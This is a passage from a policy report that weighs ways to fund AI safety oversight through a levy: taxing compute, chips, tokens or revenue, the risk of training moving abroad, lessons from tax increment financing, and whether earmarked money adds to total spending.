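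Developers can also move computing from training to inference, which means running the finished model. A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by using more computing on each problem. Suppose a large model costs $417 million to train and $400 million to run over its life, while a smaller one that does the same work costs $135 million to train and $685 million to run. The large model is $3 million cheaper before the levy, which adds $4.2 million to its cost. The smaller model falls below the threshold and owes nothing, so the developer saves $1.2 million by switching to it. The government then collects no revenue, and the same work takes $3 million more in computing.

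The amount of computing used for training can fall even without a tax. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor, and cites an estimate that 44 per cent of the company's computing power went on inference. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to be larger again. If a fund relied on a few large training runs, its income would rise and fall with these changes.

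### Chips, tokens and revenue

Chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, so officials can count them much more easily than operations. At $2 an hour, a chip in constant use does about $17,500 of work a year, so an annual charge of $175 would equal a 1 per cent levy. The blog post *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* points out that a tax on AI hardware would also help governments track who owns it. But the same chip can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather, and the charge would be the same for both. If the government collected the tax only when companies bought chips, its income would also rise and fall with data centre construction.

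Tokens are closer to what customers pay for than operations are. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that writes 1,000 tokens of website code. If its developer halves the operations needed to produce them, a tax on operations falls by half, while a tax on tokens stays the same. However, different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also depends on the language. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate rates for different families of models.

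AI companies also have an incentive to bill customers for many tokens but report few to the tax authority. Some tokens are hard for an outsider to check because the model produces them while reasoning and never shows them. A company that runs a freely available model on its own machines may not bill anyone. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips, which could be used to find such companies.

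*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* argues against taxing each request to a model, on the grounds that the greatest danger lies in training. Such a tax would encourage customers to make fewer, longer requests and developers to build more powerful models, so that each request was worth the tax. The post instead recommends a tax on training runs that rises faster than the size of the run. The argument about training seems less convincing for autonomous agents, which can do serious harm after they are trained, but a tax on tokens would still charge the same for an hour of homework help as for an hour of hacking.

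Revenue is probably the easiest base to audit, since companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. But it is hard to decide how much of it comes from AI. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the subscription by $5, the AI revenue might be the extra $5 or a share of the whole price. Taxing all revenue would avoid this problem, but it would also tax advertising and software unrelated to advanced AI. Revenue also has little to do with risk. A careful developer with many customers would pay more than a careless one with few, and a developer with no sales would pay nothing.

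### Dividing a fixed budget

If five equal developers share a $20 million budget pro rata, each pays $4 million. If one leaves, the other four pay $5 million each. The charge would rise to $6.7 million each with three developers, $10 million each with two, and the full $20 million with one, so every departure gives the remaining developers more reason to leave.

Large developers are unlikely to leave a big market over a few million dollars. A more likely problem is that the tax base used to divide the bill among them will shrink. This has happened to the United States' Universal Service Fund, which pays for rural networks and for discounts on phone and internet services for poor households, schools and health centres. Telephone companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international calls. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) calculates the percentage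 by dividing the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue (FCC, *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor*, 2026).

The analyst Billy Jack Gregg says in Broadband Breakfast's *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected to Reach Record 42.3%* (2026) that this revenue fell from about $75 billion in 2003 to $32.3 billion in 2025. The fund's needs grew only modestly, from about $6 billion in 2010 to between $8 billion and $9 billion in recent years, so the rate rose mainly because the base shrank.

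| Quarter | Share of assessable revenue that companies pay |
| --- | --- |
| January to March 2026 | 37.6% |
| April to June 2026 | 37.0% |
| July to September 2026 | 38.8% |
| October to December 2026 | 42% |
| January to March 2027 | 48.3% |

The first three figures come from *Contribution Factors*, a table published by USAC, the fund's administrator. The others come from Neenan's *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4* (2026) and *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (2026).

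The charge also reduces its own base, because telephone companies usually add it to their customers' bills and the fund does not tax that part of the bill. In the third quarter of 2026 the companies expected revenue of $7.22 billion, but about 28 per cent of this was the charge, which left $5.2 billion to tax. The fund needed about $2 billion, so the rate was 38.8 per cent. If the fund had needed the same amount, a 10 per cent fall in the companies' reported revenue would have raised the rate to about 45 per cent.

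Broadband would be a much larger base. Comcast alone earned more than $6.2 billion from fixed broadband in that quarter, more than the fund's entire assessable revenue. But Neenan reports that lawmakers have worked on the problem for years and struggled to find another influential industry to pay. Broadband companies want large technology companies to contribute.

An AI levy could have the same problem if it divided the bill by training operations and fewer runs passed the threshold each year. Two developers with runs above the threshold might pay for the oversight of a dozen. AI revenue would be a safer measure for now because it is growing. A legislature would do well to give the regulator the power to revise the measure from the start, because companies that don't yet pay would have strong reason to resist a change later.

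| Base | Measurement | Ways to avoid the levy | Stability | Fit with risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training operations | Hard without the developer's records | Smaller or divided runs, more inference, training abroad | Poor, with few large runs | Good at first, then worse as methods improve |
| Chips | Fairly easy | Renting chips abroad | Depends on construction if charged at purchase | Loose, since chips have many uses |
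| Tokens | Hard, with hidden and unbilled tokens | Under-reporting, running free models in-house | Probably good while use grows | Follows use, not danger |
| Revenue | Easy, apart from mixed products | Shifting prices to products without AI | Good while sales grow | Poor, and misses models that earn nothing |
| Pro rata shares | Depends on how the law divides the bill | Leaving, or reducing one's measured share | Good for the fund, less so for payers | Depends on how the law divides the bill |

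### Training abroad and international agreement

A developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another, because the finished model is a file. A levy on training gives developers a reason to train elsewhere. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), from the newsletter Economic Forces, argues that an American compute tax would push training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap and taxes are low.

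Whether a levy drives developers abroad depends heavily on its rate. A 1 per cent levy adds two cents to a $2 chip-hour, or $4.2 million to the example run. A foreign site that was 5 per cent cheaper would already save the developer $21 million, five times as much. A developer that had stayed in the United States despite that saving would rarely leave over another $4.2 million, but it might well leave over a 20 per cent levy, which would add $83 million.

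A country could reduce the problem by charging for a model's training when the developer sells access to the model there, wherever the training took place. Romer's proposed industry tax similarly applied to imports but not exports. If every country charged the full amount, a developer would pay it many times over, so each country could charge in proportion to its share of the developer's sales. A country with a quarter of those sales would collect about $1 million of the $4.2 million. The charge would not cover a model that a developer trained abroad and used only for its own research.

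Without agreement, governments may also undercut one another. Suppose two countries each host $2 billion of taxable computing and charge 1 per cent, so each collects $20 million. One cuts its rate to 0.5 per cent and attracts all the computing. It still collects $20 million and gains data centres, while the other collects nothing. If the other country then matches the lower rate and wins back its share, each collects $10 million. An agreed minimum rate would prevent this.

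Small countries have the most to gain from an international agreement to tax AI. In August 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, proposed an international token tax. The National reported the institute's warning that if Britain acted alone, British companies that used AI would pay a tax their foreign competitors did not. Britain would also have to ask American and Chinese developers to accept continuous audits to help it raise revenue.

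Other governments may also retaliate. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, most of them supplied by American companies. They suggest that willing countries form regional groups, and note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. The United States is in a stronger position because many of the leading developers are there. It could probably charge a low rate without waiting for other countries, but it could not charge a high rate alone.

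### Does dearer computing make developers less careful?

Safety work also uses computing power, so a compute levy makes it more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when this would do harm. Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning a race, and more safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The model describes the two as

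performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing used for each purpose. A and B measure how productive that computing is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more of it. The key quantity is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. The variable s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one.

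If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, then safety changes by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

Less computing therefore increases safety if θ is greater than α ÷ β and reduces it if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues calculated the best strategies for two identical competitors and found that the same condition determines whether a higher price makes a disaster less likely.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, s is 9, and a much higher price makes developers halve both kinds of computing. If θ is 2, s rises to 12.7 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to about 93 per cent. If θ is 0.5, s falls to 7.6 and the chance falls to about 88 per cent. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between performance and safety is probably the more likely case, which would favour making computing more expensive, but their model leaves out staff,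 data and the possibility that developers enter or leave the race.

At 1 per cent, the value of θ makes little difference. If developers used 1 per cent less computing for both purposes, s would rise from 9 to about 9.05 when θ is 2 and fall to about 8.98 when θ is 0.5. To offset that fall, research funded by the levy would need to make safety computing only about a quarter of a per cent more productive, provided developers did not cut their own research in response.

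The model does give reason for caution about exempting developers that are behind, because a tax on the leaders alone works rather like a subsidy for everyone else. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a less productive competitor often reduces safety, since a closer race gives both sides more reason to cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes related work in which dividing an industry among more firms shifted its resources towards speed. New York's revenue threshold could in principle have such an effect, but the state's charges are probably too small.

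In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the research, Jensen writes that changing the price of computing does not look like an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably do much better, because it rewards the behaviour the government wants.

The government could also exempt computing used for safety work, so that the levy makes only other work more expensive. The exemption need not reduce revenue much. Anthropic used 6 per cent of its research and development computing for safety work during one week in July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If that share was typical of the industry, the exemption would cut the revenue from a $20 million levy on such computing to $18.8 million.

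But an exemption, like a duty to spend in-house, requires someone to decide what counts as safety work. Anthropic already makes this distinction in a voluntary rule. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, but exempts safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work is which. At 1 per cent, an exemption would save developers so little that inspecting their claims would hardly be worth the cost. At 20 per cent, it would give them as much reason to relabel existing work as to do more safety research.

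### The case against taxing computing

Like Korinek and Lockwood, Economic Forces favors taxing consumption over production, citing a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. A tax on computing raises costs for drug research, fraud detection and everything else that depends on computing. Korinek and Lockwood compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", a line that Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes with approval.

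Supporters of a safety levy can reply with Pigou's argument that those who create a risk should pay for it. Critics doubt that computing does more harm than good to outsiders. Reason Foundation says computing is not a vice like smoking. Economic Forces suggests that other companies learn from each developer's work, which could justify a subsidy, although it is skeptical of claims about such side effects in general. Nobody has good enough estimates of the risks or the benefits to determine the corrective rate.

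The objection is less serious at a low rate, because the waste a tax causes grows roughly with the square of the rate. Suppose developers cut their computing by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its price. A 1 per cent levy then wastes about half a cent for every dollar it raises, and a 20 per cent levy wastes about 12 cents. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the tax and of efforts to avoid it.

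Korinek also thinks a compute tax would raise too little money to make much difference. That is an objection to using the tax to pay every citizen an income, but a weak one to using it for a safety fund, which needs far less.

The problem of defining taxable computing is harder to avoid. Economic Forces asks whether the law would cover a video game or a laptop, and predicts that companies will relabel their work or lobby for exemptions for medicine, climate research and national security. A threshold of 10^26 operations easily excludes laptops and games. But as training becomes more efficient, the government has to choose between lowering the threshold, which would tax more ordinary computing, and leaving powerful models untaxed.

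If the aim is only to raise a modest safety budget, the critics are probably right that computing is the wrong thing to tax. A government could use training operations and capability tests to decide which developers pay, then divide a fixed bill among them by revenue. New York's law would allow something close to this. Dividing the bill by revenue would not make riskier developers pay more. A government that wanted that would need a much higher charge on training itself, and enough international agreement to stop the training from moving abroad.

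## Checking that the revenue is new: tax increment financing

A fund can collect large sums of reserved money without bringing in any new revenue, if the money would otherwise have gone to schools or the general budget. Economists have studied this problem closely in tax increment financing (TIF), in which a city reserves the growth in a district's property taxes for projects there. California voters approved the first version in 1952. The United States now has more than 10,000 TIF districts, according to *Tax Increment Financing* (Calia and Vesecky, 2026), a primer from the Civic Federation, a Chicago research group.

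### How a district works

A city first draws a boundary around an area that needs investment. State laws commonly require the area to show signs of "blight", such as decaying buildings. Officials then add up the taxable value of the property inside the boundary and freeze that total as the baseline.

Owners keep paying tax on the full value of their property. The tax on the baseline still goes to the city, the school district, the county and any other body that taxes the area. The tax on any value above the baseline, known as the increment, goes into a fund for the district. In Illinois this can continue for 23 years, and for another 12 if the city and the state agree to renew the district. The district then closes, and the local bodies can tax the full value again.

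The city can spend the money as it arrives, but large building projects need money at the start. The city may therefore issue bonds and repay them from later increments, or have a developer pay for the work and reimburse the developer over time. *Improving Tax Increment Financing (TIF) for Economic Development* (Merriman, 2018) explains why borrowing helps. A developer may want a new road before building offices, while the city wants to see the offices before it pays for the road. By legally pledging future tax revenue, the city can sell bonds and build the road at once. If the offices are never built, the revenue may not cover the bonds, and either the bondholders or the city's other taxpayers lose money, though such defaults have been rare.

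The justification for TIF is that the growth would not have happened "but for" the district. If that is true, the schools lose nothing, because they would have received only the tax on the baseline anyway. Some states make a city certify this before it creates a district. In practice the test blocks few projects. Minnesota's legislative auditor reported in 1996 that cities thought a project passed if public money would make it happen sooner, or make it bigger or better. The auditor found it "difficult to imagine a development" that would fail.

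### How much of the increment is new

Suppose the property in a district is worth $100 million when the city freezes the baseline. It would have grown by 3 per cent a year anyway, and the scheme raises this to 4 per cent. After ten years its value, in millions of dollars, is

with the scheme: 100 × 1.04^10 = 148.0

without the scheme: 100 × 1.03^10 = 134.4

The increment is $48.0 million, but $34.4 million of it, or 72 per cent, would have come without the scheme. If property tax rates add up to 2 per cent, the district takes $0.96 million that year, and $0.69 million of this is not new.

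Most of that $0.69 million comes from bodies that did not create the district. Dye and Merriman (1999), in *The Effects of Tax Increment Financing on Economic Development*, give the typical shares of property tax in Illinois as 15 per cent for the city, 60 per cent for schools and 25 per cent for other local bodies. At those shares, the city gives up about $0.10 million of its own revenue, and the schools and other bodies give up $0.58 million.

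A city can therefore profit from a scheme that achieves nothing. If the property's value had grown by only 3 per cent a year, the city would still control $0.69 million of spending that cost it $0.10 million. An article from the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy adds that a city may favour projects that are not worth their full cost, because it pays only 15 cents of each dollar.

The other bodies get something back when the district closes. After 23 years, the property in the example would be worth $246 million instead of $197 million, so the schools and other bodies would collect about $0.83 million a year more than they would have without the scheme. But by then they would have given up $17.7 million. Ignoring interest and later growth, they would need another 21 years to recover it, so even a scheme that speeds up growth can leave schools with a net loss for more than 40 years.

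A frozen baseline can also hide a scheme's success. If the property would have lost 1 per cent of its value each year and the scheme kept it at $100 million, the scheme would have saved $9.6 million of value after ten years without producing any increment. The most troubled areas may therefore have the least to spend. Calia and Vesecky cite a 1999 study of 36 neighbourhood districts in Chicago, which found that 58 per cent raised less than $1 million in a decade.

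### When taxpayers bear the cost instead of schools

Whether schools actually lose money depends on state law. In Illinois, a local body first decides how much property tax it wants to raise, which is its levy. Officials then work out the rate, leaving the increment out of the property they count:

tax rate = levy ÷ (total value − increment)

Suppose a school board levies $12 million in a town with $1,200 million of property, of which $200 million is increment. The rate is calculated on the other $1,000 million, so it is 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The school board receives its $12 million either way, but the owner of a house with a taxable value of $200,000 pays $2,400 instead of $2,000. The TIF fund collects another $2.4 million by charging the school rate on the increment.

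This harms the homeowner only if the growth would have happened anyway. If the district caused all of it, then without the district the town would have had only $1,000 million of property to tax, and the rate would have been 1.2 per cent.

Calia and Vesecky explain that most taxing bodies in the Chicago area are in this position. Some can raise their levies freely. For others, including Chicago's schools, the law caps how fast their levies can grow, but they can collect up to the cap with or without TIF. Elsewhere in Illinois, a school district may hit a legal limit on its tax rate and lose revenue. A study of LaSalle County estimated that its schools lost $10.5 million this way between 1999 and 2003. The state made up about $2 million, which passed part of the cost to taxpayers in other counties. Merriman describes a 2014 study of Iowa that linked heavier use of TIF to lower spending on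 education, particularly in poorer school districts.

### What the studies found

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a district without TIF, so researchers compare places that used it with places that did not. In a 2000 paper in the *Journal of Urban Economics*, Dye and Merriman studied 235 municipalities in the Chicago area, 81 that adopted TIF between 1984 and 1991 and 154 that never had.

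| Average annual growth in taxable property value | Adopted TIF | Never adopted TIF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980–84, before adoption | 4.94% | 4.47% |
| 1992–95, after adoption | 4.96% | 7.38% |

These averages exaggerate the difference, partly because the two groups were unlike in other ways. After adjusting for tax rates, incomes, location and other factors, Dye and Merriman estimated that municipalities with TIF grew 0.79 percentage points a year more slowly, though that result could fairly easily be due to chance. The gap was larger, at 1.31 points, and statistically stronger for property outside the TIF districts. They also tested whether the kind of town that chose TIF could explain the result, and found no sign that it did.

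Their explanation is that TIF draws development into the district from the rest of the town, sometimes to places where it is less productive. This is a serious problem for the "but for" test. An office block may pass the test because the developer would not have built it on that site without the subsidy, even if the developer might have built it a mile away in the same town. In that case the town gains no property, but the tax on the building goes to the TIF fund instead of the schools. In a later article, *A Tool for Local Economic Development*, Dye and Merriman (2006) put the finding more cautiously, saying that the areas outside the districts grew no faster than similar towns without TIF, and perhaps more slowly.

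Kashian and co-authors found support for this account in data on every Wisconsin municipality from 1990 to 2003. Property values grew faster inside TIF districts than outside them, but values outside grew more slowly than they would have without TIF, and the net effect on each municipality was zero.

Lester (2014), in *Does Chicago's Tax Increment Financing (TIF) Programme Pass the 'But-for' Test?*, studied neighbourhoods instead of whole towns. The study compared 1,026 small census areas in Chicago that had received TIF with about 14,000 that had not, between 1990 and 2008. Because the city did not choose its districts at random, Lester gave more weight to untreated areas that resembled the treated ones. Lester found no effect on employment, the number of businesses or building permits, and concluded that the programme failed the test.

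*Does Tax Increment Financing Pass the "But-for" Test in Missouri?* (El-Khattabi and Lester, 2019) applies a similar method to Kansas City and St. Louis. An earlier version, *Does Tax-Increment Financing Pass the "But-for test" in Missouri* (Lester and El-Khattabi, 2017), reports no conclusive evidence that TIF affected either city's economy.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Merriman reviewed 31 studies and classed 13 as positive, five as negative, eight as neutral and five as mixed. But the more recent studies, which tend to have better data and methods, are much less favourable. None of the six published from 2015 onwards counts as positive, although two found small gains. Several of the positive studies looked only at property inside the districts, so they cannot show whether the growth came from elsewhere.

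One of the most favourable studies, of Milwaukee in the 1990s, estimated that each dollar of TIF money added $3.50 to property values, but it did not correct for the possibility that the city had put its districts where it already expected growth. At a tax rate of 2 per cent, $3.50 of property value yields 7 cents a year, so the dollar would pay for itself in about 14 years, before interest. If that were typical, TIF's reputation for financing itself would be justified.

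### The 2026 study of Chicago

The most recent large study covers Chicago, which has more TIF districts than any other American city. *Chicago's Tax Increment Financing*, published in August 2026 by the Great Cities Institute at the University of Illinois Chicago, reports that the city's districts have raised about $16.6 billion since 1984. It estimates that TIF projects caused only 1.8 per cent of the growth in property values that the districts captured between 2014 and 2023.

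They reached this figure by following individual properties over time. If a TIF project raises values, property close to it should gain more than property half a mile to a mile away. In the New York Times article *Chicago Development Program Left Poor Areas Behind, Study Says*, William Fulton, an urban studies professor, said that the two groups might not be comparable and that the researchers had probably overstated how much growth would have happened anyway. Matthew Wilson, one of the researchers, replied that the properties did not have to be identical as long as their values had followed similar trends before the project. The team had tested this for every type of property. Even when it assumed that TIF had helped every type, the share rose only to about 6 per cent.

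Wilson's reply answers much of the objection, but the method has another weakness. A new railway station might raise property values equally across a mile or more, and the comparison would then show no benefit. If a project instead drew shops away from the comparison area, the study would overstate TIF's effect. The 1.8 per cent figure is therefore imprecise, but even if the true share were ten times as high, more than four-fifths of the increment would not be new.

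The Great Cities Institute also estimates that TIF raised Chicago's property tax rates by an average of 13.7 per cent over the decade. For the owner of a $300,000 home, that meant an extra $878 in 2023. The institute assumes that the city would otherwise have used the money to hold tax rates down. Calia and Vesecky, writing before the study, argued that a city without TIF would probably still spend something on development and raise taxes or fees to pay for it. So the $878 is best read as an upper estimate.

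### How California closed its districts

California relied heavily on TIF and then almost abandoned it. In 1978 voters passed Proposition 13, which limited property tax to 1 per cent of market value and halved local governments' revenue from it. Many cities responded by setting up redevelopment agencies, the local bodies that ran TIF districts, because these could collect taxes that would otherwise have gone to schools and counties. By 2008 California had more than 400 redevelopment areas, with $28 billion of debt.

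California's constitution required the state to replace at least some of the money that schools lost, so taxpayers across the state were helping to pay for each city's projects. The state tried to take back some of the agencies' revenue, but voters blocked this in 2010 by passing Proposition 22. With the state short of money after the recession, the legislature voted in 2011 to dissolve the agencies, and they closed in 2012. Governor Jerry Brown said the state would gain $1.7 billion at once and $400 million a year after that. The tax revenue went first to the agencies' existing debts, and the rest went back to schools and other local bodies.

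California probably gave up little growth by doing this. Merriman describes a 2015 study by Charles Swenson, who compared areas inside the redevelopment zones with areas next to them. Swenson found little measurable effect on jobs, poverty, incomes or rents in the 1990s, and little business growth in the following decade.

### What Chicago does with the money it cannot use

Chicago has kept its districts but now returns much of their revenue. WTTW News' *TIF Districts Boosted Property Taxes but Failed to Spur Development* (2026) reports that $1.59 billion went into the city's TIF funds in 2024, over 51 per cent more than in 2020. Each year the city declares some of the unspent money surplus and distributes it among the local bodies according to their shares of the property tax bill.

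The surplus reached $712 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026, according to Calia and Vesecky. Chicago's schools received 55.4 per cent of the city's property tax in 2023, so a similar share of the 2026 surplus would give them about $554 million. The city gets a share too, and it decides the size of the surplus while preparing its own budget.

These surpluses are further evidence that much of the revenue was not new. Calia and Vesecky report that TIF revenue more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, while the number and cost of the projects stayed roughly the same. If the projects were causing the growth, revenue would probably have tracked their number and cost more closely, though some of the growth could be a delayed effect of older projects.

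Returning the money does not fully undo the diversion. The schools receive it late and cannot predict the amount. Chicago Public Schools has lowered the surplus it assumes in its budget for this reason, according to the Civic Federation's *Tax Increment Financing* page. Some of the money also cannot be returned. The city has paid banks and other financial institutions more than $2 billion in interest and fees, nearly 17 per cent of everything the districts have spent, according to WTTW News' account of the study. The surpluses will probably also shrink, because many of the oldest and largest districts expire by 2035.

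### The case for TIF

Developers in poor neighbourhoods say that citywide averages miss the projects that mattered most. David Doig leads a nonprofit developer that has worked since 2010 to revive Pullman, on Chicago's Far South Side. In Ecker (2026), *Study Questions Chicago's TIF Payoff; Developers Defend Its Impact*, Doig argues that nothing would have happened there without TIF, which paid for new roads, water pipes and sewers. Doig also objects to the surpluses because they take money out of neighbourhoods that still need it. Doig and the researchers could both be right, since a programme can be essential on an abandoned industrial site and still collect most of its revenue in places that were growing anyway.

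Defenders also argue that TIF prevents free-riding. Suppose a city spends $4 million on a road that raises property tax revenue by $1 million a year. Local government as a whole recovers the cost in four years. But the city receives only 15 per cent of the extra tax, or $150,000 a year, and would wait almost 27 years. It might not build the road, even though the road is plainly worth building. If it did, the schools and the county would benefit without contributing. TIF solves this by making every taxing body that will gain from the growth help pay for the road. The argument is sound as long as the road causes the growth, so it too depends on the "but for" test.

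Cities also say they have few other ways to pay for such work. Congress restricted the tax-exempt bonds that many of them had used, most sharply in 1986, and Proposition 13 limited what Californian cities could raise on their own. Briffault (2010), in *The Most Popular Tool*, describes TIF as the most widely used local programme for financing economic development in the United States. Merriman, however, points to an alternative, special assessments, which tax only the area that benefits, much as Colombia's valorization tax does.

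### Reforms to the baseline and to consent

One reform is to let the baseline rise. Juan González, another of the Chicago researchers, proposed indexing it to inflation in an interview on Fox 32 Chicago, according to the Great Cities Institute's summary of the broadcast, *Chicago Report* (2026). In the $100 million example, the choice of index has a large effect after ten years.

| Baseline rule | Baseline ($ million) | Increment ($ million) | Share of increment that is not new | Tax taken that year ($ million) |
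| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 100.0 | 48.0 | 72% | 0.96 |
| Rises 2% a year | 121.9 | 26.1 | 48% | 0.52 |
| Rises 3% a year | 134.4 | 13.6 | 0% | 0.27 |

The 3 per cent baseline works only because it equals the growth that would have happened anyway, which nobody knows in a real district. A city could estimate it from the growth rate of the surrounding town. But if the district draws development away from the town, growth there will slow, the baseline will rise too little, and the fund will receive tax on buildings that would otherwise have gone up in the town.

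Another approach is to take less revenue from other public bodies, or to ask for their consent first. The transit districts that Illinois authorised for Chicago in 2016 do not take the schools' share of the increment. When Dallas created a district in its Deep Ellum neighbourhood, the city planned to contribute 85 per cent of its tax on the increment, and the county 55 per cent of its own. Merriman recommends letting schools, counties and other bodies opt out.

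California went further when it allowed a new kind of district in 2015. The law limits these districts to poor or high-crime areas, bars them from using school taxes and requires the consent of any other body whose taxes they use. A quarter of the money must go to affordable housing, and bonds need the approval of 55 per cent of voters. These rules protect the schools but leave cities much less to gain from creating a district, and Merriman thinks they have made TIF unattractive compared with other tools.

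Consent seems a better safeguard than a stricter "but for" test, because a city that wants a district can find a consultant to say it is necessary. A county that has to give up its own revenue will want to see the evidence.

### Reserving the growth in AI tax receipts

A new levy on compute largely avoids this problem because it does not take its revenue from an existing tax. If the government charges $4.2 million on a training run that used to owe nothing, most of that is new revenue. The exception is any other tax that the payer saves as a result. If developers could deduct the levy from their taxable profits, a $100 million levy would reduce corporate income tax paid into the general fund by $21 million, at the American federal rate of 21 per cent. Developers that make no profit would save nothing at first, though they could have larger losses to deduct later.

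The same problem arises if a legislature reserves part of an existing tax. For example, it could cap the general fund's share of the taxes on AI companies and data centres at today's amount and promise all the growth to AI safety work. This would be politically attractive because nobody's tax bill would rise. But the money would come out of the general fund, just as a TIF district's increment comes partly out of the schools' revenue.

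Rapid growth would make the diversion much larger than in a typical TIF district. Suppose a state collects $100 million a year from data centres, and this would grow by 25 per cent a year with or without a safety fund. After five years the state collects $305 million, and the fund receives the $205 million increase, about two-thirds of the total. Suppose instead that the safety work makes customers more willing to use AI and raises growth to 26 per cent. The fund then receives $218 million, of which $205 million, or 94 per cent, would have come anyway.

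A TIF fund can take nearly all the property tax on a new building, leaving little for schools and other local services. The New York Times reports that Google's Midwest headquarters in Chicago paid $7.6 million in property tax in 2025, of which 98.2 per cent went to a TIF fund and $73,126 went to the city's schools. The fund's share could be even higher for a data centre built on farmland. If the land was worth $5 million when the city froze the baseline and the finished building is worth $1 billion, the fund would take 99.5 per cent of the tax. The local fire service would get almost none of it, despite having a large new building to protect.

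A "but for" test would be even harder to apply to an AI safety fund than to a TIF district. Researchers could compare thousands of Chicago neighbourhoods with and without TIF, but a country has only one AI industry. Safety research might well increase AI companies' sales by preventing accidents or winning customers' trust, but it might also reduce them by showing that a product was too dangerous to sell. Neither effect would make the research less worthwhile, but a fund that received more money when AI sales rose would have an awkward financial stake in which effect its research had.

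The government could reserve only the revenue above an official forecast, which would leave schools and hospitals the growth they had planned on but would not make the money new either. If the state forecast growth of 25 per cent and got 35 per cent, the fund would receive $143 million in the fifth year only because the forecast was too low. The general fund would lose money that the government could have spent on anything.

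Taking money from the general fund for safety research may still be a good decision, but the legislature should compare the research with what else the money could buy. A fixed annual sum would make that comparison much easier than a share of future growth, because legislators would know how much they were giving up. To raise revenue that the general fund would not otherwise have had, they need a new charge, such as a compute levy or an assessment like New York's.

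## Checking that the money adds to total spending

A levy can bring in revenue that no other public body would have received and still add little to safety research, because the legislature and the developers may respond by spending less of their own money. The amount by which a levy raises total spending is

net addition = L − G − P

where L is the levy's revenue, G is the public money that the government withdraws because of the levy, and P is the private money that developers and donors withdraw. If a $100 million levy leads Congress to appropriate $30 million less and developers to cut $20 million from their in-house safety work, the net addition is $50 million. Congress then has $30 million for other purposes, and the levy costs developers $80 million overall instead of $100 million. All this can happen even if the fund spends every dollar of the levy on safety research.

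G and P are hard to observe because they depend on what would have happened without the levy. In a growing field, a withdrawal can look like no change or even an increase.

| Safety spending ($ million) | Year before the levy | Next year without the levy | Next year with the levy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public appropriations | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Developers' in-house work | 200 | 250 | 230 |
| Levy fund | 0 | 0 | 100 |
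| Total | 250 | 330 | 380 |

Here the levy adds $50 million to total spending in its first year, half of the $100 million it raises. Total spending rises by $130 million, more than the levy raises, but it would have risen by $80 million without the levy. The other half of the levy replaces other money, even though Congress cuts nothing and developers spend more than before.

### Why earmarked money should not stick, and why some does

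Suppose a legislature would spend $80 million on safety research without a levy, and a levy then raises $60 million earmarked for that research. If the legislature still wants total spending on the research to be about $80 million, it can cut its own contribution to $20 million and use the $60 million it saves for roads or lower taxes. With $60 million more in revenue, the government might spend a little more on everything, but only a tiny share of the $60 million would go to additional safety research.

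The earmark forces spending up only if it raises more than the legislature wanted to spend. If a levy raised $100 million, the legislature could withdraw its whole $80 million and the research would still receive $20 million more than before.

Economists make a similar prediction about federal grants to American states. They expect a state that receives an unconditional grant to raise its spending by only 5 to 10 per cent of the grant, as it would if its residents' incomes rose by the same amount. But Hines and Thaler (1995), in *The Flypaper Effect*, report that many studies found much larger increases, some close to 100 per cent. The effect's name comes from the economist Arthur Okun, who remarked that "money seems to stick where it hits".

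Part of the flypaper effect comes from how researchers measured it. Inman's review *The Flypaper Effect* (2008) describes Brian Knight's work on highway grants, which tend to go to states that already want to spend more on roads. A simple comparison suggested that states spent every extra grant dollar on highways. Once Knight accounted for the states' preferences, the data ruled out an effect that large, but not a smaller one.

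Inman thinks politics explains most of what remains, because voters have only loose control over what officials do with outside money. In New York, large school districts spent all of their extra state aid, while small districts treated it much like a rise in local incomes.

The effect can also fade. Inman cites a study of Title I, the federal programme that supports the education of poor children. When a district's aid rose, its spending rose by the full amount in the first year, but within three years most of the money had gone back to voters as lower local taxes. Other studies found lasting effects, but an AI levy could still appear to add much more to total spending after one year than after four.

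### Lottery money for schools

Earmarked taxes and lotteries are closer to an AI levy than grants are. In *The Effect of Earmarked Revenues On the Level and Composition of Expenditures*, Dye and McGuire (1992) studied total state spending and three common recipients of earmarked money: schools, highways and local governments. They found that an extra earmarked dollar either had no effect on spending or raised it by much less than a dollar, and that spending was unchanged or lower where earmarked revenue made up a larger share of a programme's budget.

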